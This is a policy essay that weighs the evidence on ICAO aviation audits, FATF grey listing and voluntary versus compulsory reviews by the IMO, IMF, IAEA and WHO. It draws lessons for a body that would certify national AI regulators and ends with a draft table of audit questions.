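To mark 25 years of the programme, ICAO published a chart comparing the actual number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with a projection. The projection assumes that traffic grew as it did but the accident rate stayed at the lowest level recorded between 1975 and 1999. After 1999, the actual number falls well below the projection.

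The projection assumes no further progress after 1999, though its use of the lowest earlier rate is fair, since a worse year would have made the programme look even better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest earlier rate was one fatal accident per million flights, and that traffic then doubled from 20 million flights a year to 40 million. The projection would be 40 fatal accidents a year. If better cockpit warning systems alone had halved the rate, the actual number would be 20. The chart would have a gap of 20 accidents even if the audits had done nothing.

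ICAO acknowledges that new technology and other safety measures contributed to the fall, so the chart cannot isolate the effect of the audits. Trager and colleagues also cite falling accident numbers when they recommend ICAO as a model, and that evidence has the same weakness.

Fatal accidents have also become too rare for a single year's figures to show whether the programme works. Among scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes, ICAO counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. At the end of 2024, 54 of the 187 audited states had an effective implementation (EI) score below 60%, and at most a handful of them can have had a fatal accident in 2025. A country with a poor regulator will usually get through a year without a fatal accident, so its safety record makes its oversight look better than it is.

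Comparisons between countries are more informative. In 2007, ICAO used the results of 53 audits to test whether states that did worse on each critical element had higher accident rates. Its *Current Status of Implementation of the Safety Critical Elements* (2008) reported a "very strong" relationship for resolving safety issues, licensing, surveillance, and the state's system and functions. The relationship was medium for regulations, guidance and staff qualifications, and weak for legislation.

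If this pattern still holds, a rising EI could be misleading. States have always scored highest on legislation, which was least associated with accidents, while their score for resolving safety issues has risen by only two points in ten years. However, ICAO tested each element separately. Countries that are good at surveillance are probably also good at licensing, so the test does not show which matters more, or whether both are just associated with something else, such as wealth.

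Two studies by Tyler Spence also considered countries' wealth. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose, a statistically significant result regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, and again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities. Fatality rates were also associated with a country's GDP and population.

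Corruption and education, like wealth, may be hidden causes. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that countries with poor airline safety also tend to have more deaths on the roads and at work, and that corruption and education each helped to predict this overall tendency to have accidents. ICAO does not audit roads or factories, so its programme can hardly explain the whole pattern. A country with honest officials and a well-educated workforce would probably get a good EI, and would probably have few crashes even without audits.

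These studies give a foreign government some reason to treat a high score as a sign of safer flying, but they are much weaker evidence that audits made flying safer. To test that, researchers would need to follow countries over time and compare the change in accident rates after an audit with the change in similar countries that ICAO had not yet audited. They could do the same with American downgrades and European bans, which have clear dates and affected some countries but not their neighbours. Such studies are hard to find, even though the data go back decades.

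## How does FATF rate countries, and what does its grey list do?

FATF rates a country's laws and practice separately, while ICAO's main score combines them. Unlike a bad result from ICAO, one from FATF influences banks and investors as well as governments, so it can cost a country money even where no foreign law requires a penalty.

### Rating laws and results

*The participation of low and middle-income countries* (Maslen, 2023) describes the scope of FATF's standards, known as the 40 Recommendations. Under these standards, countries should criminalize money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money) and require banks and some other businesses to check who their customers are. They should also make it possible to find out who really owns a company, supervise the businesses that handle money, and help foreign investigators.

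Assessors give a country one rating per Recommendation for technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist. They then rate effectiveness against the 11 Immediate Outcomes, the list that Trager and colleagues would imitate for AI. One outcome is that investigators pursue money laundering and courts punish it severely enough to deter others. Another is that criminals permanently lose their property. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026) sets out the two scales.

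| Technical compliance | Shortcomings in the law | Effectiveness | How far the country achieves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Negligibly or not at all |

A country with a well-drafted confiscation law can be compliant on paper and still get a low effectiveness rating for confiscation if its prosecutors hardly ever use the law. Assessors use cases, statistics and interviews to judge how far the country achieves each outcome. Two teams could therefore rate the same country differently, which could not happen if they were only counting satisfactory answers.

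### From paperwork to a published report

FATF calls its assessments mutual evaluations because experts from other member countries carry them out with FATF's secretariat. Nine regional bodies evaluate most of the countries that are not FATF members.

An evaluation takes more than a year. The country first sends an account of its laws and institutions, and the assessors review its technical compliance mostly from these documents. They also study the country's risks to decide where to look hardest. For instance, they might ask many questions about casinos in a country with a large casino industry. The country then submits evidence of its results, and the assessors spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and private firms.

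After the visit, the assessors write two drafts of the report, and reviewers check whether the ratings are consistent with those of other countries. The report then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, which debates the findings and proposed ratings. According to Maslen, the members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, not counting the country under review, so one friendly government is not enough to save that country from a bad rating.

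FATF also needs consensus to put a country on a list, so any member could in principle block a listing. An AI certifying body that copied FATF's voting rules would have well-protected ratings, but its penalties would be open to the same veto.

FATF began its current round of evaluations in 2024. The procedures for this round (FATF 2022), last amended in June 2026, set a six-year cycle, compared with roughly ten years for the previous round. FATF schedules countries according to the age of their last assessment, their level of risk, and the size of their economy and financial sector. Each country receives a list of key actions to complete within three years. A country that fails to complete them automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of FATF's concerns.

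The deadline makes the new round stricter, but few results exist yet. FATF adopted the first two reports in October 2025. By June 2026 it had reached Canada and Türkiye, and it planned to publish their reports that autumn after one more quality check (FATF, 2026). The regional bodies switch to the new method only when they finish their previous round, so for several years FATF will be comparing countries rated under two different methods.

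### Monaco's route on and off the grey list

Most evaluated countries have weaknesses that call for some follow-up, and a minority have weaknesses serious enough for a special review. Institute for Financial Integrity gives four results that can send a country there:

- ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations;
- one of those ratings on at least three of the six most important Recommendations;
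- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

A country that is compliant or largely compliant on 32 Recommendations, including all six of the most important ones, comfortably passes both legal tests. If its effectiveness is substantial on two outcomes, moderate on seven and low on two, it still goes to review, because nine of its effectiveness ratings are low or moderate, including two that are low. Compliance on paper is therefore not enough to keep a country off the grey list. FATF also considers the size of a country's financial sector when deciding which cases to pursue.

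Monaco went through the whole grey-listing process after MONEYVAL, the regional body for much of Europe, adopted a critical evaluation of it in December 2022. A country in this position gets a one-year observation period, with outside help, to fix the main faults. If it makes too little progress, a regional review group drafts an action plan in consultation with it. The country's political leaders must commit to the plan, and FATF then adds the country to the grey list, as *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* explains.

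In June 2024, Monaco committed to an action plan that mostly required it to use powers it already had. It had to ask foreign authorities more often to find and seize criminal assets, seize more suspect property at home, and impose penalties that would deter launderers. It also had to give its financial intelligence unit, investigating judges and prosecutors more resources. The review groups meet listed countries three times a year to hear about progress and give advice.

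In its grey list statement of June 2026, FATF (2026) made an "initial determination" that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. Monaco stayed on the list because a team of experts first had to visit and confirm that the reforms had begun, that the authorities were sustaining them and that the political commitment remained. FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, after 28 months. *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026) reported the decision in terms that show how much a small financial centre cares about the label.

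The October plenary also removed Bulgaria after three years on the list, Côte d'Ivoire after two and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after four. The list shrank from 22 countries to 18. Vietnam stayed on it, and The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026) reported that FATF had warned the country about slow reform.

A country can miss its deadlines and face nothing worse than staying on the grey list. Haiti committed to its action plan in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023. By June 2026 every deadline in both plans had passed with work unfinished, and FATF encouraged both countries to continue. A harsher response would be hard to justify in Haiti, where the state has been struggling to function at all. But a government that is merely slow might also learn that it can stay on the list for years without facing stronger measures.

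The black list is FATF's strongest form of naming and shaming. Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on it, and unlike grey-listed countries, they have repeatedly failed to deal with their weaknesses. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF asks other states to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, meaning restrictions that protect the financial system from those countries. For Myanmar, it asks only for enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and payments.

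### How the label becomes a cost

FATF encourages governments to consider a grey listing in their risk analysis, but it does not ask anyone to apply enhanced checks to listed countries. Its June 2026 statement also discourages "derisking", in which a bank cuts off a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. De Koker (2024), in *FATF greylisting*, finds FATF's position confusing. A listing is supposed to be good news, because the country is carrying out a plan, yet FATF presents it to the rest of the world as information about risk.

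Some governments go further than FATF and attach legal duties to a listing. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which takes FATF's grey list into account, and banks, lawyers and accountants must apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). These checks do not end as soon as a country leaves the grey list. The Commission announced in December 2026 that it would drop Monaco from its list, but the European Parliament and the Council still had to scrutinise the change. After FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from the grey list in February 2024, the Parliament voted to keep it on the EU list.

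Britain has recently loosened its rules on grey-listed countries. In January 2024 it began to treat every country on either FATF list as high-risk automatically. Since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), it has required enhanced checks on the basis of a listing alone only for countries on the black list. British firms must still apply these checks wherever they find a high risk for other reasons.

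A grey listing can make it unprofitable for a large bank to serve a small bank in the listed country. A small bank usually sends dollars or euros abroad through an account at a larger foreign bank, its correspondent. Suppose the correspondent earns $40,000 a year from that account, and the grey listing leads it to spend $50,000 a year on extra checks. It can charge more or close the account. Closing it may make sense even if all the small bank's customers are honest, because the correspondent also has to consider the risk of being fined for missing a dishonest one.

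The Institute for Financial Integrity reports that banks also use the ratings in evaluation reports in their own risk scores, and may scrutinize or reject clients from countries that do badly. Affected firms then have a reason to lobby their government for reform or at least, the institute adds, for a better standing with FATF. A government may find it easier to improve its standing than to reform.

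A public finding about a national AI regulator can have effects without a trade ban, as FATF's grey list does, but only if private firms already fear the risk that the finding describes. Banks check foreign customers because their own regulators punish them for handling criminal money. A company that buys a foreign AI service has much less reason to care who regulates the developer, unless its own government makes it liable for the choice.

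### How large is the cost?

The largest estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), which used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold compared capital inflows with and without a grey listing, using machine learning to choose which of many other influences on investment to control for. On average, a listing was associated with a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. They also estimated falls of 3.0% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for portfolio investment such as shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows, including bank loans.

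For an economy of $100 billion, the overall estimate would mean $7.6 billion less money coming in, a large penalty for a label that formally requires nothing. I would be suspicious of any forecast for a particular country based on this estimate, because FATF doesn't choose countries at random. A government that neglects its financial regulators may also be neglecting other things that investors care about, and control variables can only account for measured differences. Investors may also have left when the bad evaluation came out, more than a year before the listing.

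Studies of payments and bank flows find smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment messages. After a grey listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Svetlana Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, 2017) found no general stigma effect of FATF listings on cross-border bank flows.

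These results can be partly reconciled, because a country that receives 10% fewer payments can lose a lot of money or very little, depending on which payments stop. Offshore centres may also attract some customers through their reputation for secrecy, which would offset the losses from more cautious ones. Still, the estimates vary too much for the 7.6% figure to serve as the expected cost of a listing, let alone of losing an AI certificate. Britain's change of June 2026 offers a better test, because researchers can now compare how British and EU banks treat the same grey-listed countries.

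### Laws, enforcement and laundering

There is good evidence that a listing leads countries to pass laws, patchy evidence that it leads them to enforce those laws better, and almost no evidence that it reduces money laundering.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse studied the listing process that FATF adopted in 2010 and found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing to FATF's standard. Morse argues that much of the pressure comes from markets, because banks and investors use the list to judge risk and governments want to keep their access to capital. This fits the way banks behave, but listed countries also get a detailed plan, regular meetings and outside advice, any of which could speed up a new law.

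The threat of a listing may matter as much as the listing itself. FATF's 2021 evaluation gave South Africa 67 actions to complete. By the time FATF listed the country in February 2023, De Koker writes, only eight strategic deficiencies remained. He argues that the timing makes little sense, because the country posed much less risk by then than when the evaluation came out. But South Africa may have moved so fast because it could see the listing coming. Comparing listed countries with unlisted ones would miss this effect, since some unlisted countries reformed under the same threat.

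FATF wrote in its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. The figure is probably an average pass rate across countries and Recommendations, and it covers only technical compliance. It is often cited as the share of countries that comply with FATF's standards, but it cannot sensibly mean that three quarters of countries passed all 40.

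The effectiveness ratings in the same report are far worse. 52% of countries had the laws and regulations needed to find out who really owns companies, including shell companies used to hide stolen money, but only 9% of countries did so effectively.

Part of the gap comes from the way FATF measures progress. A country that passes a missing law can ask for a better technical rating between evaluations, as South Africa did in 2023, when FATF re-rated 18 of its 20 deficiencies. But FATF has mostly updated effectiveness ratings only at the next full evaluation. The average rating for laws can therefore rise while the average for results stays flat, even if both are improving. ICAO's return visits have a similar effect on its scores. Still, the gap is too big for timing alone to explain, and the 76% doesn't prove that FATF works, because it covers only laws, the easier half of the test.

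Action plans do push countries beyond legislation. FATF wants Kenya and Bolivia to increase their money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, and the site visit before removal lets experts check what has changed. More prosecutions are better evidence than a new statute. But a prosecutor who needs a higher number can bring ten simple cases against people who lent out their bank accounts and leave the lawyer who organised the scheme alone. De Koker also warns that a demand for "sustained" improvement can keep a country on the list for three years or more, because it takes that long to show that an increase has lasted. He adds that FATF has listed nearly half of the world's jurisdictions at some point, some of them repeatedly, which suggests that not all the improvements lasted.

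It is much harder to tell whether less laundering takes place, because laundering is hidden. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes*, estimated that about $1.6 trillion was laundered in 2009, or 2.7% of world GDP, and that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal proceeds moving through the financial system. These estimates are old and rough, and seizures would not count money that criminals never tried to launder because the controls deterred them. There is no comparable series of later estimates that would show whether laundering has fallen, and none that would separate listed countries from the rest.

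A body certifying AI regulators would have a similar problem. It could count the evaluations a regulator ordered and the releases it blocked, much as FATF counts prosecutions, but it could not directly count the disasters the regulator prevented.

### Who pays for the pressure?

A listing harms many people who have no influence over financial regulation. If a correspondent bank closes an account, a family may pay more to receive money from a relative abroad, and a charity may be unable to pay its staff. De Koker points out that a listing also affects a country's trading partners, so several listings in one region can make each other worse. After FATF's meeting in February 2024, 12 of the 21 grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa. By the end of October 2026, four of 18 were.

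Charities have had trouble with banks well beyond the listed countries. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall (2017) found that two thirds of American non-profits working abroad had difficulties such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. American sanctions and banks' general caution contribute to this, so the survey does not show how much of it comes from FATF. FATF also affects charities more directly. In Recommendation 8, it tells countries to protect non-profits from abuse by terrorist financiers, and governments can use this as an excuse to restrict non-profits that criticise them.

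FATF replies that banks and governments that do this are misapplying its standards, which call for measures in proportion to the risk. It has also strengthened Recommendation 1 to support access to banking and then, in June 2026, amended Recommendation 6 so that financial sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. It admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer. Its action plans for countries such as Haiti and Lebanon now specify that authorities should monitor at-risk non-profits without disrupting legitimate work. It has also revised the listing process to focus on countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system and to give more support to countries with little capacity.

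These changes do more to fix the rules than the incentives. A bank may be fined for keeping a risky customer but usually faces no penalty for dropping a harmless one, and FATF's encouragement does not change that. FATF also relies to some extent on banks' caution. Finance ministers hurry to finish their action plans partly because they expect banks and investors to react badly, so a grey list that nobody reacted to would do less harm but probably produce less reform.

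De Koker thinks FATF could keep enough pressure on countries without the current grey list, because the black list would remain as a threat and banks would still read the evaluation reports. He would also give countries another six to twelve months before a listing, or set a fair period for each one. Giving countries more time seems safer than abolishing the list. South Africa had dealt with most of its deficiencies before its listing, and a few more months might have kept it off the list. Abolishing the list would have removed the deadline it was working towards.

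## Should reviews be voluntary or compulsory?

ICAO and FATF review countries whether or not those countries want it. Many other international reviews happen only when a government asks for one, and the designers of an AI certifying body would have to choose between the two approaches. Arguments about this choice often mix it with three others: who carries out the review, who can read the result, and whether a bad result has consequences for the country. Almost any combination is possible, including a compulsory review that is confidential and carries no penalty, or a voluntary one that ends in a public report that alarms investors.

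The table compares the ICAO, IMO and FATF schemes with three others. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses whether countries' financial systems are stable, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear regulators, and the World Health Organization (WHO) runs "joint external evaluations" of how ready countries are for health emergencies.

| Scheme | Must a state accept? | Who reviews | What the public sees | Cost of a bad result |
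|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Yes, since 1999 | ICAO staff and experts on loan from states | Scores and summaries | Other states may restrict its airlines |
| IMO | Yes, since 2016 | Auditors nominated by governments | Only what the audited state allows | No direct penalty |
| FATF | Yes | Experts from other countries and the secretariat | The full report | Possible grey listing |
| IMF | Yes, for 47 jurisdictions | IMF staff and outside experts | Usually the main report | Possible market reaction |
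| IAEA | No, except under EU law | Regulators from other countries | Usually the report | None |
| WHO | No | International health experts | Usually the report and scores | None |

### How aviation and shipping audits became compulsory

ICAO's programme was voluntary at first. In 1995 some states complained that ICAO could not ensure that every state met its safety obligations, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO then offered assessments of licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, funded by donations from willing governments. It assessed 67 states in two years, a little over a third of its members, and shared each result only with the state concerned.

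These assessments revealed a worldwide problem, and in 1997 a conference of the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits. They reasoned that if ICAO audited every state and paid for the audits from its regular budget, all states would face the same criteria. ICAO wrote a single agreement for every state to sign and allowed no changes to it. By January 2025, its audits and other checks had covered 97% of its members.

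Most governments may have accepted reviews without much compulsion. Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's Council, told the journalist Warwick that states had the political will to follow the standards but were badly informed or lacked money or legislation. About 85 states had by then asked for a voluntary assessment. Governments were also unlikely to avoid outside assessment, because the FAA had been assessing foreign regulators since 1992. A government that expected a US assessment anyway might well have preferred an audit whose rules it had helped to write. However, Flight International reported that some states occasionally refused to recognise ICAO's mandate on grounds of sovereignty.

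ICAO made audits compulsory before it required their results to be made public. From 1999 it gave all member states a summary of each audit, and later the full reports. Public summaries became compulsory only in March 2008, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

The IMO took nearly ten years to move from voluntary to compulsory audits. Its *Historic background* records that voluntary audits began in September 2006 and had covered 67 member states by December 2015. That was about four in ten of its members. Since audits became compulsory in January 2016, the IMO has audited 165 member states.

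The number of voluntary audits partly reflects how many the IMO could carry out. Lloyd's List's *Members jostle for position in IMO audit* described states queuing for audits, with many waiting until the following year. But according to a presentation by the IMO (2013), 69 states had volunteered after seven years, so most members had not come forward.

States can no longer refuse an IMO audit, but they had already accepted the duties being audited. Sekimizu, then the IMO's secretary-general, explained in *High Level Symposium on International Maritime Developments in the Caribbean* that a state that joins a shipping convention takes on a legal duty to enforce it, but that enforcement varied a lot between countries. He also said the audit scheme was meant to bring states together rather than embarrass them. The publication rules fit that aim. Under IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*, each audited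 state decides how much of its report to release, and the IMO publishes general lessons without naming countries.

### The IMF and the countries that stayed away

The IMF's experience is the most relevant to AI because some of the countries that mattered most stayed away. The IMF and the World Bank launched their financial sector assessments in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that after six years, 20–25% of systemically important countries (those whose financial troubles could spread to others) had still not had an assessment. These included the United States, China and most of the emerging markets in South East Asia. About a third of the countries whose financial systems looked vulnerable had not had one either.

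Their absence also made many countries that had already taken part reluctant to ask for an updated assessment until all the major economies had been through a first one. By June 2005 only 11 countries had received an update under the regular programme, and only three of those were systemically important.

The evaluators nevertheless advised the IMF to keep the programme voluntary. Assessments seemed to work better when the authorities felt they "owned" them. The evaluators also hoped the IMF could attract more countries by openly naming the ones it most wanted to assess. If too few volunteered within several years, they said, the IMF should consider making assessments compulsory.

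The 2008 financial crisis led the IMF to make assessments compulsory for some members. Members of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to take part, and the United States completed its first assessment in 2010. That September, the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010) announced the requirement for members with systemically important financial sectors. The list grew from 25 jurisdictions to 47 in 2021, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. The most important jurisdictions must have an assessment at least every five years, and the others every ten.

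However, the IMF made only part of the programme compulsory. Its staff must examine risks to financial stability in the listed countries, but countries can still choose whether to have a detailed assessment of their compliance with international standards for supervising banks, insurers and markets. An AI certifying body would mostly check compliance with standards, so its work would be closer to the part that governments kept voluntary.

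Regular compulsory reviews of the most important countries also left less room for the others because the budget was limited, as the IMF's *Review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2014) acknowledged. More than half of the assessments in the years before 2021 were still voluntary, according to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021). But a certifying body that audited the main AI states first could easily end up with little time for small countries that wanted help.

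### Reviews by invitation

The IAEA's reviews of nuclear regulators show that a voluntary scheme can attract powerful states. A team of senior regulators from other countries compares the host's laws and practices with the IAEA's safety standards, then makes recommendations. The United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and India have all invited a team. States are probably more willing to do so because they choose the timing and face no trade restrictions if the report is bad. In the European Union, however, the law has since 2009 required member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years.

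A government that invites a review does not have to act on the advice. In 2007 a review team advised Japan to clarify how its nuclear regulator and its Nuclear Safety Commission divided their responsibilities. Japan replaced both bodies only after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Earlier reform might not have prevented the accident, but the reviewers had identified a real weakness and could not make the government fix it.

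The WHO started its joint external evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed the limits of relying on governments' own reports. Foreign experts work with national officials to score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies, and more than 100 countries have volunteered for one. A good score can be misleading, though. The United States did well in its 2016 evaluation and then recorded more deaths from COVID-19 than any other country. The evaluators had looked at laboratories, plans and trained staff, which are a poor guide to how political leaders will behave in an emergency.

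It is hard to tell whether states follow advice from voluntary reviews more or less often than advice from compulsory ones. After voluntary IMF assessments, the authorities in 11 of 25 countries that the evaluators studied closely began to publish reports on financial stability or added stress tests to them, although other influences also encouraged these changes. In a 2021 survey, governments told the IMF that they had carried out most of its recommendations and gave politics as the main reason for ignoring the rest. The survey covered compulsory and voluntary assessments together, and it relied on governments' reports of their own compliance. After 151 compulsory shipping audits, the Nautical Institute's *Executive Decisions at the IMO* reported that states had yet to complete far too many of the required corrections.

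### Candour or coverage?

Supporters of voluntary review argue that officials speak more freely to visitors they have invited. An AI regulator that wants help may admit that its evaluators cannot interpret a test for dangerous abilities, while one that faces an unwanted audit may coach its staff to hide this. A voluntary scheme can also start with a few willing states and improve its questions as it goes. Even preparing for a review can help states find gaps in their own administrations, as the IMO found with its voluntary maritime audits.

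Much of this candour depends on what happens to the findings. An official has more reason to hide a problem if the answer will appear in a public report or close an export market than if it will go only to the auditors. The IMO has combined compulsory audits with limited publicity, so a state does not need the right to refuse a review to speak privately with the reviewers. It is also unclear how much making reviews voluntary improves results. Governments that volunteer are probably more interested in reform to begin with, which would make voluntary reviews look effective even if they changed nothing.

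Another argument for voluntary review is that going without one can make a country look bad. Suppose the quality of AI regulators is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and foreign customers assume that any country without a review is average for the unreviewed group. At first that average is 50, so every country whose regulator scores above 50 gains by volunteering. The average of the remaining countries is then 25, so those above 25 volunteer too. If this continues, only the worst regulators stay unreviewed, and reviews don't need to be compulsory.

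Evidence from finance partly supports this argument. Investors told the IMF's evaluators that a country's failure to take part, or to publish its report, was generally the most significant signal from the programme. But this was not enough to bring in the United States or China. Investors had plenty of other information about such large economies and could hardly avoid dealing with them. Only 18% of the authorities surveyed said they had volunteered in order to send a signal to international capital markets, while 80% said they wanted an independent assessment. AI customers would probably put even less pressure on governments, since few choose a model based on who regulates its developer.

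The main advantage of compulsory audits is that they reach states that would never volunteer. They also make comparisons fairer, because volunteers may be much better or worse than the states that stayed out. And they help when governments are waiting for one another, which held back updates at the IMF. A state may accept an audit it dislikes if it knows its rivals must accept one too.

Compulsory reviews get auditors into a country, but the auditors still depend on that country for accurate data. The IMF acknowledged in its 2014 review that its teams cannot normally check the accuracy of the data they receive, even in countries that have to take part.

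Governments can also delay reviews. ICAO recorded seven postponements in 2025, against 20 completed activities. Delay has been a bigger problem in its separate aviation security programme, where ICAO (2025) counted 34 postponed activities between 2022 and 2024, and states asked to postpone about 30% of audits. ICAO publishes a bulletin naming the states that postpone safety audits, but this evidently does not deter all of them. Some delays are reasonable. The IMO, for example, has postponed audits of Haiti and Yemen, where auditing the maritime authority was unlikely to be a priority.

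The IMF seems to have less of a problem with late reviews. It publishes a list of members whose reviews are more than 18 months overdue, and in May 2017 it found no compulsory financial assessment that late (IMF 2017). However, these assessments were compulsory for only a few countries, most of which had large, capable financial authorities. A certifying body could publish a similar list, but it would also need a rule for when a postponement counts as a refusal. Otherwise a state that expected to lose its certificate could keep it by repeatedly postponing its review.

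### Voluntary reporting on AI

The best-known voluntary AI review scheme covers firms rather than states. It is the reporting framework that the OECD launched in February 2025 for the Hiroshima code of conduct. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, label AI-generated content and organise their internal governance, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including several leading American developers.

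The framework makes it easier to compare what companies say they do, and a company that publishes a false answer risks being caught by its own employees or by journalists. But a developer can decline to take part, the OECD does not audit the answers, and a worrying answer carries no penalty. Both of Lorvia's developers could file excellent reports while the AI office had only two evaluators and had never ordered a test. The framework would not reveal this, because nobody asks the office any questions.

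An auditor of states could still use the reports. If a developer reported that it tests every model for dangerous biological abilities, the auditor could ask the national regulator whether it had checked the claim, and what it would have done if the claim were false.

Among existing schemes, UNESCO's readiness assessments are closer to a review of states. They help governments compare their laws and institutions with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and dozens of governments have used them. The assessments are meant to help a country plan, and a weak result has no consequences abroad. The World Internet Conference surveyed 24 countries using public information, so it did not need governments' cooperation but could not examine regulators' files. Government AI institutes have also tested models together, which can build shared methods without giving anyone the right to inspect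 a partner's work.

### A staged path

A certifying body could start with voluntary reviews and add the harder elements one at a time. In the first stage, teams drawn mostly from other countries' regulators would visit volunteers and give them confidential reports. These trials would show which questions reveal a weak regulator and whether two teams would reach the same conclusion. The volunteers should include at least one country with frontier developers, because questions that work in Lorvia may be useless for a regulator that oversees a company with thousands of researchers.

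In the second stage, audits would become compulsory for the states where failure could do most harm to others, much as the IMF began its compulsory reviews with 25 jurisdictions. Permanent staff would lead the audits to keep standards consistent, and all member states would receive the findings. The body would publish its findings in the third stage, and other states would attach trade consequences to them only in the fourth. By then, every audited state and the auditors themselves would have had a chance to correct their faults.

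Lorvia might volunteer for a review in the first year, learn privately that its office could not judge a safety test, and get help hiring and training evaluators. A compulsory audit two years later would check whether the office now ordered tests and acted on the results. Lorvia would need a guarantee that the certifying body would not use Lorvia's early admissions as evidence against it, so the later auditors would have to find any remaining faults themselves.

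ICAO took about three years to move from its first voluntary assessments to compulsory audits, while the IMO took more than nine and the IMF about eleven. The IMO decided in 2009 to make its audits compulsory, but it had to amend several treaties first, which took until 2016. AI models change too quickly for a delay like that. The founding agreement for AI reviews could set the date of each stage, so that states would not have to negotiate again before the first compulsory audit.

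A fixed timetable would probably deter some governments that might have joined a purely voluntary scheme. It would also force the certifying body to proceed before its methods were perfect, so states might reasonably ask for the right to delay the trade penalties if early audits proved unreliable. They should be more reluctant to accept a voluntary stage with no end date. The IMF's evaluators warned that voluntary participation was leaving gaps among the countries that mattered most, but the IMF's members closed those gaps only after a global financial crisis.

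## What would an auditor of an AI regulator examine?

Auditors need a list of questions whether a state invites them or has to accept them. ICAO's eight elements are a good starting point, because most of them would suit any authority that oversees a dangerous technology, but a few need adjusting. The two elements on laws and regulations could become one on legal powers. Independence and budget need separate questions, because a government that wants a national AI champion could fund its regulator generously and still pressure it.

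The table gives one draft question for each element. The last column lists documents that a ministry might hand over but that would prove very little.

| Element | Question | Evidence that would settle it | Document that only looks like evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can the regulator demand test results and stop a release? | A clear statute, and an order that a developer obeyed or a court upheld | A statute whose powers nobody has used |
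| Independence | Can a minister or a company overturn its decisions? | Files on decisions that went against a major national developer | A charter that promises impartiality |
| Budget | Can it pay for the work its duties require? | Accounts showing what it spent on evaluators and computing | A press release about future funding |
| Qualified staff | Can its own people interpret a test for dangerous abilities? | Staff explaining a past test report to the auditors, line by line | An organisation chart |
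| Technical guidance | Do evaluators follow a written method? | Case files in which different evaluators applied the same method | A handbook copied from another country |
| Licensing or approval | Can a model fail? | Releases that the regulator refused, delayed or changed, with reasons | A long register of approved models |
| Surveillance after release | Does the regulator look for problems itself? | Faults it found before the developer or the press reported them | A web page for reporting incidents |
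| Sanctions | Do developers fix faults because the regulator makes them? | Faults traced from discovery to a verified repair, with penalties for delay | A schedule of maximum fines |

ICAO expects the law to give inspectors access to aircraft, premises, staff and records, so an auditor of an AI regulator should ask whether its inspectors can see the model, its logs and the engineers who built it. About 35% of states have trouble controlling the exemptions they grant to airlines. An AI regulator should have to list its exemptions too, including any for research or national security. Only 44% of states have an independent authority to investigate aviation accidents. If an AI regulator approves a model that later causes harm, a separate body should investigate, because the regulator's approval may be part of the cause.

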